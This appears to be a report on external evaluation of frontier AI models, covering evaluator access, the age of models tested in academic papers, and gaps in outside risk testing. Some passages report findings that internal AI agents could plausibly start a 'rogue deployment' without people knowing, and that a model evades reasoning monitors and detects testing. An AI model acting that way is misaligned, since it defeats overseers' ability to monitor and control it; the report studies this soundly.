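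OpenAI's right to block publication mattered more for Sol than it would have for a model that was easy to measure. METR had no reliable estimate of Sol's time horizon and based its judgement partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR would have needed OpenAI's consent to publish any conclusion that depended on scores that were still confidential. Deeper access can therefore improve an evaluator's judgement while giving the developer more control over whether that judgement is published.

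Developers have legitimate reasons for some of these restrictions. METR itself thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets, and thieves can target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its infrastructure. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this kind of relationship can affect the timetable and the text. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to The Indian Express. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback but stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that the risk of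 deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced some of their decisions about the text, and a contractual right to publish wouldn't remove that pressure.

### What could make evaluations faster

**Automation.** METR already uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspect runs, and says it is working to speed up the process. Automated sorting is probably the easiest improvement, because it lets reviewers spend their time on the runs that matter. Automated judgement is riskier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing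 key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The agents still helped the team cover more material than it could have read, but someone had to check their work.

**Standing access.** Evaluators can do much of the preparation before a launch if they already have a working relationship with the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March and wasn't tied to any release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Some of this work carried over when METR evaluated Sol that summer, because OpenAI only had to update its answers to key parts of the pilot's questionnaire.

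Standing access takes up developers' time too, though Charnock and colleagues mention that other industries use measures such as a dedicated liaison. Standing access would also help evaluators who already have access much more than it would help newcomers.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary ones, a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith research from lawsuits and a technical one that would protect it from account suspensions. Researchers would have to follow established practices for reporting security flaws.

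An attacker can claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues would make protection depend on conditions that someone can check afterwards, such as responsible disclosure and no misuse of sensitive information. They also warn against leaving a gap in which neither the developer nor the evaluator is liable for harm. In cybersecurity, companies commonly publish rules that invite outsiders to report flaws, and AI developers could make similar promises without waiting for a law. There is no good estimate of how many days such promises would save, but they would let researchers start on the day of public release without asking permission.

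**Shared tooling.** In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its in-house software, to Inspect, open-source software from AISI that many evaluators use. It didn't re-measure all its old models, partly because some would have needed significant changes to their scaffolds (METR, 2026). Shared software should save work in the long run, because one group's fix can help everyone else.

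The evidence that Inspect has made METR faster is weak so far. Switching to Inspect may have delayed the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which came out just after the switch. METR's delays then fell, but they rose again with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Inspect may have saved time while the models became harder to measure, but the delays alone can't show how large each effect was.

**Funding.** METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should relieve some of its shortages. Its next large round of measurements came out 98 days later. The money may have helped, but METR may already have started that work. It also plans to spend the money on incident investigations, risk assessments and other projects that won't necessarily speed up its results on new models.

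Who pays for an evaluation also matters. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, but it has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Paying evaluators directly is probably the quickest way to get more of them, since a large consulting firm can move staff onto a funded project. But Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have such business with the companies they assess.

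Outside evaluation is also limited by the number of people who know how to do it, which more money can't immediately increase. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers, including graduate students, extra training and paid work on audits. Many of them already have the technical skills, so this could be quicker than training newcomers, but universities would have to manage conflicts of interest when these researchers later look for jobs at AI companies.

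## How old are the models that academic papers test?

The newest model tested in an academic paper is typically nine to eighteen months old when the paper comes out, judging by three studies from 2026. In many cases a better model was already available when the researchers ran their tests. These ages don't show how soon outsiders first test a new model after its release.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 candidate papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. It then used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, to select papers based on their titles and abstracts. This left 18,574 papers that tested named models and reported a numerical result, in fields such as medicine, education, law and coding. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab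 and Loucif, 2026) used fixed search patterns to find model names in 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) covers 40 publications chosen by hand from the year to 17 July 2026.

| Study | Usable records | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 | Capability gap to the best model available when the tests ran | Median of 10.45 ECI points |
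| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 | Time from the newest model's release to publication | Mean of 6.08 quarters in mid-2026 |
| Iacono | 40 | Time from the newest model's release to publication | Median of 281 days |

The first measure compares models on the day of the tests, so it leaves out publication delay, which the other two include. The medical figure is also a mean, which a minority of very old models can raise. In all three studies, the typical paper tests a model that is no longer the newest. The two large studies also show papers falling further behind, but Iacono's covers only one year of papers, so it can't show a trend.

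### How far behind the best model

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

The gap varied widely between papers. About 17% tested the best model available, while a quarter had a gap of more than 16.7 points. The median gap by field ranged from 3.09 points for scientific reasoning to 12.63 for education.

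The test dates are the weakest part of this calculation, because most papers don't give them. Gringras and Salahshoor could extract text from 4,757 full papers, and only 18.4% of those stated when the tests took place. For the rest, they assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the day of the model's release if that was later. They chose 180 days because it is roughly the typical time from submission to publication.

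For a paper published on 1 January 2026, this rule gives a test date of 5 July 2025. GPT-5 came out a month later, so the paper's gap doesn't include GPT-5's advance. The true gap is larger than the estimate if the tests took place in December, and smaller if they took place in early 2025.

The size of the median gap depends largely on the assumed delay of 180 days. The gap would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 points with a delay of 365 days, and it stays positive throughout this range.

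Among the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor don't identify a single cause, but one may be that 180 days is too short. If papers typically appear about a year after the tests, the median for the whole collection would also be close to 3.52.

The other possibility is that papers with dates differ from the rest. Medical papers gave a date 28% of the time and coding papers only 5%. Papers that tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have often been at or near the top, were also much more likely to give a date than papers that tested models from smaller families. The papers with accessible full text were also more likely to be from 2023 and 2024, before the gap grew to its present size. Both explanations are probably partly right, but these data don't show how much each contributes.

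A range of about 3.5 to 10.5 points is therefore a better summary than the headline figure. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the range equals roughly three to ten months of progress.

The search adds further uncertainty, because Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search terms caught only about 60% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. A sample of the missed papers tested models that were, if anything, slightly further behind the frontier. Two human coders also agreed on a paper's main model less often than the study's plan required.

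### Choosing a weaker sibling

A paper can lag behind the frontier because the researchers tested an older model or because they tested a smaller, cheaper version of a current one. Gringras and Salahshoor call the second problem "tier lag". They count it when a higher-scoring model from the same family was available at the time of the tests and came out within 90 days of the tested model. Testing GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available would be an example.

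About a third of the papers with a usable score (4,014) had a better sibling available by this definition, and the median difference between the siblings was 12.63 points. This median is larger than the overall median gap because it excludes papers that had no better sibling available.

The 12.63-point median is less reliable than it looks. The definition requires a better sibling, so the difference is always positive. Also, 2,588 of the papers involve the same pair of models, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which would put the pair just outside the 90-day limit and lower the median to 8.54 points. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median is zero.

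The study is better evidence that researchers often use the weaker model in a family than of how much they lose by doing so. It also doesn't show why they do it. Price is a likely reason, since a large experiment can cost far more on a top model than on a small one, but Gringras and Salahshoor didn't carry out their planned analysis of what researchers could afford.

### Are papers falling further behind?

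The gap that Gringras and Salahshoor measured grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45), about a third of the yearly rise in the best available score. Researchers were moving to better models, but the scores of the models they tested rose only about two-thirds as fast as the best available score.

In medicine, the mean age of the newest model in a paper rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026. Some of this rise would have happened even if no researchers had become slower. A model ages once its developer stops updating it, so the mean age would rise if all researchers kept testing the same models.

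Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore estimated how fast the age would have risen if researchers had kept testing the same mix of models. As a simplified example, suppose half of all papers test a discontinued model that is two quarters old, and the other half test a family whose newest version is always one quarter old. The mean age is 1.5 quarters. A year later, the discontinued model is six quarters old, and with the same mix the mean would be 3.5, a rise of 2 quarters. But if only 25% of papers still test the old model, the mean is 2.25, a rise of 0.75. Switching to the newer family has offset 62.5% of the 2-quarter rise.

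With real papers, the mean age in quarter $t$ is

$L_t = \sum_f w_{ft}\,\ell_{ft}$

where $w_{ft}$ is the share of papers whose newest model belongs to family $f$, and $\ell_{ft}$ is the mean age of the models in those papers. Bin Tareaf and colleagues kept the shares at their 2023 values and let only the ages change. Under these conditions, the mean age would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The actual rise was 0.329 per quarter. The share of the ageing that researchers avoided by switching was therefore

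$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 0.56$

or about 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 65%. Researchers would have needed to offset all of it to keep the mean age constant.

### What could distort the medical figures

The method overstates some models' ages and understates others. The most serious overstatement arises because Bin Tareaf and colleagues count "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which by their table had its last release in early 2023. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times, so a doctor who tested "ChatGPT" in 2025 most likely used a much newer model. The 2,070 records that named GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT had a median age of eight quarters.

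Gringras and Salahshoor also treat a plain "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, so the two studies agree partly because they share this assumption. The assumption matters most for the oldest models. In 185 of their 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, but only 33 of these papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others mentioned ChatGPT without giving a version. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead used each paper's date to decide which model "ChatGPT" meant, the overall median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points, so this mistake accounts for only a small part of their result.

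In a similar check in the medical study, the mean age still rose by 0.237 quarters per quarter among papers that named a model family with a release in 2024 or later. This restriction excludes papers that mention only ChatGPT.

But this figure is flawed too, because the study's table of release dates has no entries after 2025. A paper published in the second quarter of 2026 therefore gets a model age of at least two quarters, even if it tested a model released that spring. The table also dates the latest DeepSeek release to early 2025 and lists Kimi as discontinued since 2023. However, Iacono's collection includes preprints from May and June 2026 that tested DeepSeek V4 models, and one of them also tested Kimi-K2.6.

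Other choices make the models look newer than they were. Bin Tareaf and colleagues assume that a study used the latest release of the model family it names. They count a summer 2025 paper that names GPT-4 as a test of GPT-4.1, released that spring, even if the study used the original GPT-4 from 2023. Under the opposite assumption, that every study used the family's earliest release, the mean age rose by 0.673 quarters per quarter, about twice as fast as under their assumption.

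Only half of the records named a model that the study could date, because the search covered only titles and abstracts. Medical papers are very likely falling further behind, since the age of the models they test rose under every assumption, but the estimated increase of 0.329 per quarter is rough.

### How much of the age comes from publication delay?

A model's age at publication is its age when the researchers tested it plus the time they then took to publish. Iacono's table of individual papers lets readers separate the two in a few cases.

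Cheung and Zhang asked GPT-4o about the nature of science on 25 October 2024, when the model was 165 days old. Their article appeared 474 days later. The model was 639 days old by then, and publication delay accounts for about three-quarters of that age. By contrast, Xiao and Wang ran the last tests for their article on predicting social decisions only 46 days before publication, but those tests used GPT-4o, which was already about 14 months old.

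Two articles with Sheikhalishahi as lead author provide the clearest comparison. Both tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Persian medical exams in September 2025. One was published in December, when GPT-5 was 118 days old, and the other in May 2026, when it was 274 days old. The 156-day difference therefore arose after the tests.

Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, avoid much of this delay. In Iacono's collection, the newest model had a median age of 56 days in the 14 preprints and 395 days in the 25 journal articles. However, three of the preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, tested models that were between 455 and 722 days old. The 40th record, a laboratory report from OpenAI, tested a model that was 49 days old.

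These medians can't serve as estimates for the whole field, because Iacono chose publications for variety rather than at random and changed the direction of the search whenever a field, a task or a type of model seemed to be missing. Without a random sample, researchers can't calculate how far the medians are likely to be from the true ones. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro suggested many of the candidates, and nobody else checked the coding. All 40 publications tested an OpenAI model, and 14 of the 25 journal articles came from a single journal, *Scientific Reports*.

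The median for journal articles also depends on which articles Iacono chose. Swapping a single article for another could have changed it from 395 days to 322 or 446. The collection is most useful for its list of each paper's models and dates, which readers can check.

The medical study partly supports the contrast between preprints and journals. The median preprint tested a model that was one quarter old. However, only 36% of the preprints named a model in the title or abstract, and those may not be typical of the rest.

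### Why randomised trials test older models

A randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to use an AI model or do without it, gives stronger evidence about real effects than exam questions do. The median trial in the medical study tested a model seven quarters old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that, after adjusting for publication date, trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than ordinary empirical studies did. A different statistical method gave a smaller difference of 1.57 quarters, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

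Papers may report on older models because trials are slow. Researchers usually need one to two years to write a protocol, get approval, recruit and follow participants, and go through peer review. They may start with a new model and publish after its developer has replaced it.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that a tested model's age depends more on which model researchers choose than on how long the study takes. Of the 58 trials that named a datable model, 62% tested a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. The other 22 trials tested families that were still getting new versions, and their models were almost exactly as old as those in ordinary studies (a difference of 0.02 quarters, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.55). If study length were the main reason trials test older models, these 22 should have tested older models too.

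This test is weaker than it seems. It covers only 22 trials, and the study assumes that each paper used the newest version of its model family available at publication. If one team tested GPT-4 in 2023 and spent two years on a trial, while another tested GPT-4.1 and published within weeks, the study would give both models the same age as long as both papers came out in the same quarter and named GPT-4. Eleven of the 22 trials named GPT-4. The measure can hardly detect a delay within a family that is still getting updates, so it is not surprising that the study found none there.

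Slow research could also partly explain the high share of discontinued models. A team that planned a trial in early 2023 had good reason to choose ChatGPT, but by the time it published, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' method would count that model as discontinued. They acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out an effect of study length. They found that trials name older model families than other studies do, but their data don't show whether the researchers chose an old model or finished too late.

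If trials test older models partly because researchers choose them, trials could test newer ones without becoming faster. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to the newest model available when they register the trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model later. But if they replace it partway through, some participants will have used one model and some another, and the average effect might not describe either model.

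### When an old model is good enough

A study of an old model can still reach a lasting conclusion. Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from "claim currency", which is how far a conclusion still holds after the models have changed. A ranking of models may be out of date after one release, but a finding about whether students trust a chatbot, or how a hospital fits one into its routines, may hold for years. Colbran and colleagues studied students' views of a GPT-4o chatbot, and the model was 758 days old when the study was published, but a university may still learn a good deal from it about what students want. Research on social harms often needs long observation.

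Findings about capability are more likely to go out of date, especially reports that a model failed at a task. If an older model could do the task, a newer one probably can too. Iacono gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems on which OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. The two tests used different set-ups, so not all of the improvement came from the model, but a reader who relied on GPT-4o's score would have badly underestimated GPT-5.

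It would therefore be a particular problem if papers with negative conclusions tested older models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign of this. The models tested in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available model than those in positive papers, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

The defence of testing old models works only if a paper's conclusion is limited to the model tested. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. A doctor who reads that AI fails at a certain diagnosis can't tell from that sentence that the researchers tested a small model from two years ago.

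Neither of the large studies shows how many conclusions would change with a newer model, because nobody reran the experiments. On an easy task where the old model already scored close to 100%, a new one may make almost no difference.

### Exact versions, dates and reruns

The easiest remedy is for researchers to report exactly which model they used and when. A name such as "GPT-4o" is often not enough, because a developer may change the model and keep the name. Only seven of Iacono's 40 publications gave a dated version or something equally precise.

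Bin Tareaf and colleagues report a much higher rate. They found that 67.8% of the medical publications that named a model also specified its version, with the share rising from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. But they accepted an access date or a technical setting in place of a version. Randomised trials had the lowest rate among empirical studies, at 50%, although they should already report the version under CONSORT-AI, the main guideline for trials of AI in medicine.

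Their conclusion that nobody can tell which model half of the trials tested goes too far, because they looked only at titles and abstracts, and authors often give such details later in the paper. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before answering. They found that 2.2% of abstracts said whether the mode was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. They also cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 96.9% gave the model version but only 50.9% gave the date of the queries. Missing dates may therefore be a bigger problem than missing versions, at least in leading journals.

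Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it leaves out any of three:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the paper's claims are about the best models, the ones in everyday use or a particular tier
- whether the reasoning mode was on, if the model has one

This would take about two sentences in most papers. The test date is on the full checklist but not among these three, even though missing dates caused the largest uncertainty in Gringras and Salahshoor's own study. A separate document describing the checklist does make the date a condition, and they say they haven't yet reconciled the two versions. They also want funders to pay for access to current models.

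Iacono proposes that authors date their claims, writing that a certain version achieved a certain score on a certain day instead of that language models achieve that score. When a journal accepts a paper, the authors would add a short note listing newer models and saying which conclusions they might affect. This requires no new experiments and seems well worth doing.

Rerunning the tests on a newer model is more informative but takes more work. Iacono suggests that authors choose in advance a few cases that could change the conclusion, such as the hardest questions or the most dangerous mistakes, test a successor on those, and publish the new results alongside the old ones. Only three of the 40 publications had clearly done something like this. In one, Kliem and colleagues tested ChatGPT on treatment guidelines for prolonged seizures in 2023 and 2024, then added GPT-5 just before their article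 came out in August 2025. GPT-5 was 21 days old at publication, but most of the research was much older.

A small rerun could still miss a change, because a new model may fail on cases that the old one handled well. Iacono only proposes the idea, and lists whether small reruns predict the results of full ones as an open question. Small reruns also wouldn't work for most trials, because researchers would have to recruit new participants. There is no direct evidence yet that any of these remedies would make the literature more current. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but they note that linking any change to the new reporting rules would take a separate study.

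## Which models and which risks do outsiders leave untested?

The largest gaps in outside testing concern facts that only developers hold, such as how much energy went into training a model and who labelled its data. Outsiders also tend not to test small updates, models that a company uses only internally, or cheap models below the frontier. For dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, the size of the gap depends on whether a developer's one-sentence summary counts as an outside result.

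### Seven areas of social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published with their models with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave in seven areas. A report got 0 for saying nothing about an area, 1 for a vague mention ("we check for bias"), 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to understand the test. For energy and money, a report could also get 1 for technical details, such as the type of chip, that would let a reader estimate energy use or spending.

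Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. This comparison is unfair to developers because a developer that reports nothing on an area gets a zero, while a third party appears in the data only if it tested something. Of the 1,522 developer scores, 873 are zeros for areas missing from a launch report. Without them, the developers' average would be about 1.8, so third parties would lead by about 0.8 points instead of 1.9.

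The zeros are useful for finding the gaps. In this table, each third-party result is one source's result for one model.

| Area | Developer launch reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
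| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Just over half of the third-party results are about sensitive content, which outsiders can test with little more than a set of prompts. None cover the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues write that third parties give more detail in all seven areas, but they had no third-party results on labour to compare.

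American models get the most third-party attention, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues think this is mainly because these models are popular, though they admit they also favoured well-known models when choosing their sample. Developers in other countries and their users have much less outside evidence to rely on.

The scores measure how fully a source describes a test, so a carefully documented but badly designed benchmark could get a 3. Third-party papers had to be peer reviewed, which probably raised their average score, since reviewers tend to ask for more detail about methods. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo because those cover other risks, such as biosecurity, so their study can't show how well outsiders cover dangerous capabilities.

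### What outsiders can't measure on their own

Anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model and measure the electricity it uses. But to estimate the energy used to train a model, outsiders need to know how much computing the developer used. To convert that energy into emissions, they also need to know where the data centre is, and one developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't reveal even the zip code.

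The study found 101 third-party results on sensitive content for Anthropic's models, which are all closed, and none on environmental costs. It found 18 results on environmental costs for Alibaba's models, which were all open in this sample, but none for DeepSeek's, which were also open. Open weights make some of these measurements possible, but outsiders don't always take them.

Training data is hard to study from outside for a similar reason. If a model repeats a private document word for word, it was probably trained on that document, but it may also have been trained on documents it doesn't repeat. Outsiders can therefore identify some of the training documents this way but can't compile a full list.

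Labour conditions don't show up in a model's answers, so an outsider would need to know how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for which tasks. More testers wouldn't help much, but a reporting requirement might. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run these evaluations only if they support sales, affect business results "or if regulation forces us".

Developers have shown that they can report some of this. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. Another interviewee said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

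Developers also leave out details of the tests they do run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None included an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark, or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

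These omissions can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think the version OpenAI used may have been too easy to tell the two models apart.

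### Dangerous capabilities

The next table covers five areas: biology, cyberattacks, autonomy (including the ability to do AI research), deception and other misconduct, and safeguards. It draws on METR's list of model reports as of 20 November 2026, the developers' own documents and AISI's publications, including *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026). Where an entry is marked "Not checked", an outside result may well exist.

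| Model | Biology | Cyberattacks | Autonomy | Deception and misconduct | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | not checked | AISI report | no METR report | not checked | not checked |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | SecureBio test, result not checked | AISI report | no METR report | AISI post | Gray Swan test, in OpenAI's summary |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | not checked | not checked | no METR report | not checked | not checked |
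| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | not checked | not checked | METR test, in Anthropic's summary | not checked | not checked |
| Gemini 4 (Google), Muse (Meta) and Grok (xAI) | not checked | not checked | no METR report | not checked | not checked |

METR had not published a report on any of the newest models by 20 November 2026, but they had been out for less than two weeks. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released the last of its Gemini 4 models on 18 November. The lack of reports on any model from Google, Meta or xAI is more significant, because METR's list goes back to March 2023. METR has published time horizons for some Gemini models, but those are single measurements.

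The cyber results are the strongest evidence in the table. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

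AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The results show what someone could do with a stolen, unprotected copy or after fully bypassing the safeguards, but not how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Judging the risk from the public version requires results on both capability and safeguards, and the table has an outside result for GPT-6.2 Astra only on capability.

By contrast, outsiders without the developer's help can test a public model's safeguards, at some legal risk, but Charnock and colleagues point out that these safeguards can hide what the model is capable of.

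Outside testing matters most in biology, because the developers themselves are unsure of the risk. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The latest judgement of models' ability to do AI research also comes from the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

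Deception may be getting harder for outsiders to test. Evaluators such as Apollo depend heavily on reading a model's reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is shorter and more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's system card includes an outside test by AISI of how well people can monitor that reasoning. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested.

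### Untested or unpublished?

A blank in the table could mean that no outsider tested the model, or that someone did and never published the result. METR tested Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic wrote that the testing was consistent with its own view that the model was well below its staff in ability to do AI research. Anthropic wrote much the same about METR's testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released them in June. METR's list has no report on any of the three models, so readers know that METR tested them and broadly agreed with Anthropic, but not which tasks METR used or what reservations it had.

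There are also weaker hints of private testing. METR says xAI has given it access and free tokens, so it may have tested Grok even though it has published no report on it. AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains its first public analysis of the trends it found. Such an analysis can show that models are improving without giving results for any particular model.

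Even a published review can rest on evidence that readers can't see. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR tried to mark where such evidence had informed its conclusions, but readers still have to take much of the evidence on trust.

Outsiders also review system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they are. This is useful, but it doesn't fill a cell in the table because Simula didn't test the models.

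Measured coverage can depend heavily on how these cases are counted. For GPT-6 Astra, outsiders' own reports cover two of the five areas in the table (40%), but counting any sign of an outside test raises that to four (80%). The lower figure is better for judging what the public can check, and the higher one for judging whether outsiders had a chance to find a problem and tell the developer.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some results private, since a detailed report on biological weapons, for example, could help someone build one. But they could usually say that they had tested a certain model for a certain risk in a certain month without revealing anything dangerous, though contracts may forbid even that. If developers allowed it, a simple public register of tests would let readers distinguish risks that went untested from those that were tested privately.

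### Updates between major releases

The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). That is about one a week, and twelve came out in the last six weeks of that period. If a team needed 20 business days to test each model for a single risk, testing all 44 would take 880 business days, or nearly a full year's work for four teams.

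Nobody could fully evaluate every update at that pace. The usual approach is to test the big releases and assume that small updates are similar, and the EU Code of Practice allows signatories to skip an outside test on roughly these grounds. For cyberattacks, the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra supports this approach. GPT-6 Astra had already compromised AISI's hardest network, though it took longer and cost more than its successor, so its result alone would have been a fair warning about GPT-6.2 Astra.

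The same update changed more on other risks. GPT-6.2 Astra crossed OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which no earlier public release had done. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. An outside test of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would therefore have been out-of-date evidence about GPT-6.2.

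Updates can also change safeguards on purpose. TecAdmin reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. That figure doesn't show whether the model also lets more harmful requests through. On the day it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic also released Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to organisations that pass its checks. One capability test could cover both versions, but their safeguards need to be tested separately.

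Evaluators could save work by running a fixed set of automated tests on every update and doing a full evaluation only if the results change noticeably. This would catch a sudden drop in resistance to known jailbreaks, but it would be much less reliable for detecting deception, because the model may recognise the tests.

### Models used only inside companies

Companies use some models internally for weeks or months before release, and may never release others. Ordinary customers can't test these models, and there is no release date from which to measure a delay.

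METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 is the main exception. METR tested internal models and received other non-public information, such as how the companies' staff used the models. It concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

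This finding is more serious than most that come from testing public models, and it concerns a risk that a test on release day can't address. But METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after its access ended on 16 March. By then, some of the companies may have been using stronger models.

METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and each could then approve which non-public evidence was published, according to a METR thread reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. That is reassuring about these four companies, but xAI and the Chinese developers didn't take part.

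METR has since published a proposal for how developers could produce such evidence with its help. It covers what internal incidents reveal about a company's models, whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It also covers whether training might be hiding worse behaviour, which outsiders can hardly study without information from the developer. The proposal would help most with companies that already cooperate.

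### Widely used models below the frontier

The most capable model is usually not the cheapest, and many people use another model. Google offers Gemini 4 Hydrogen free up to a limit. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra.

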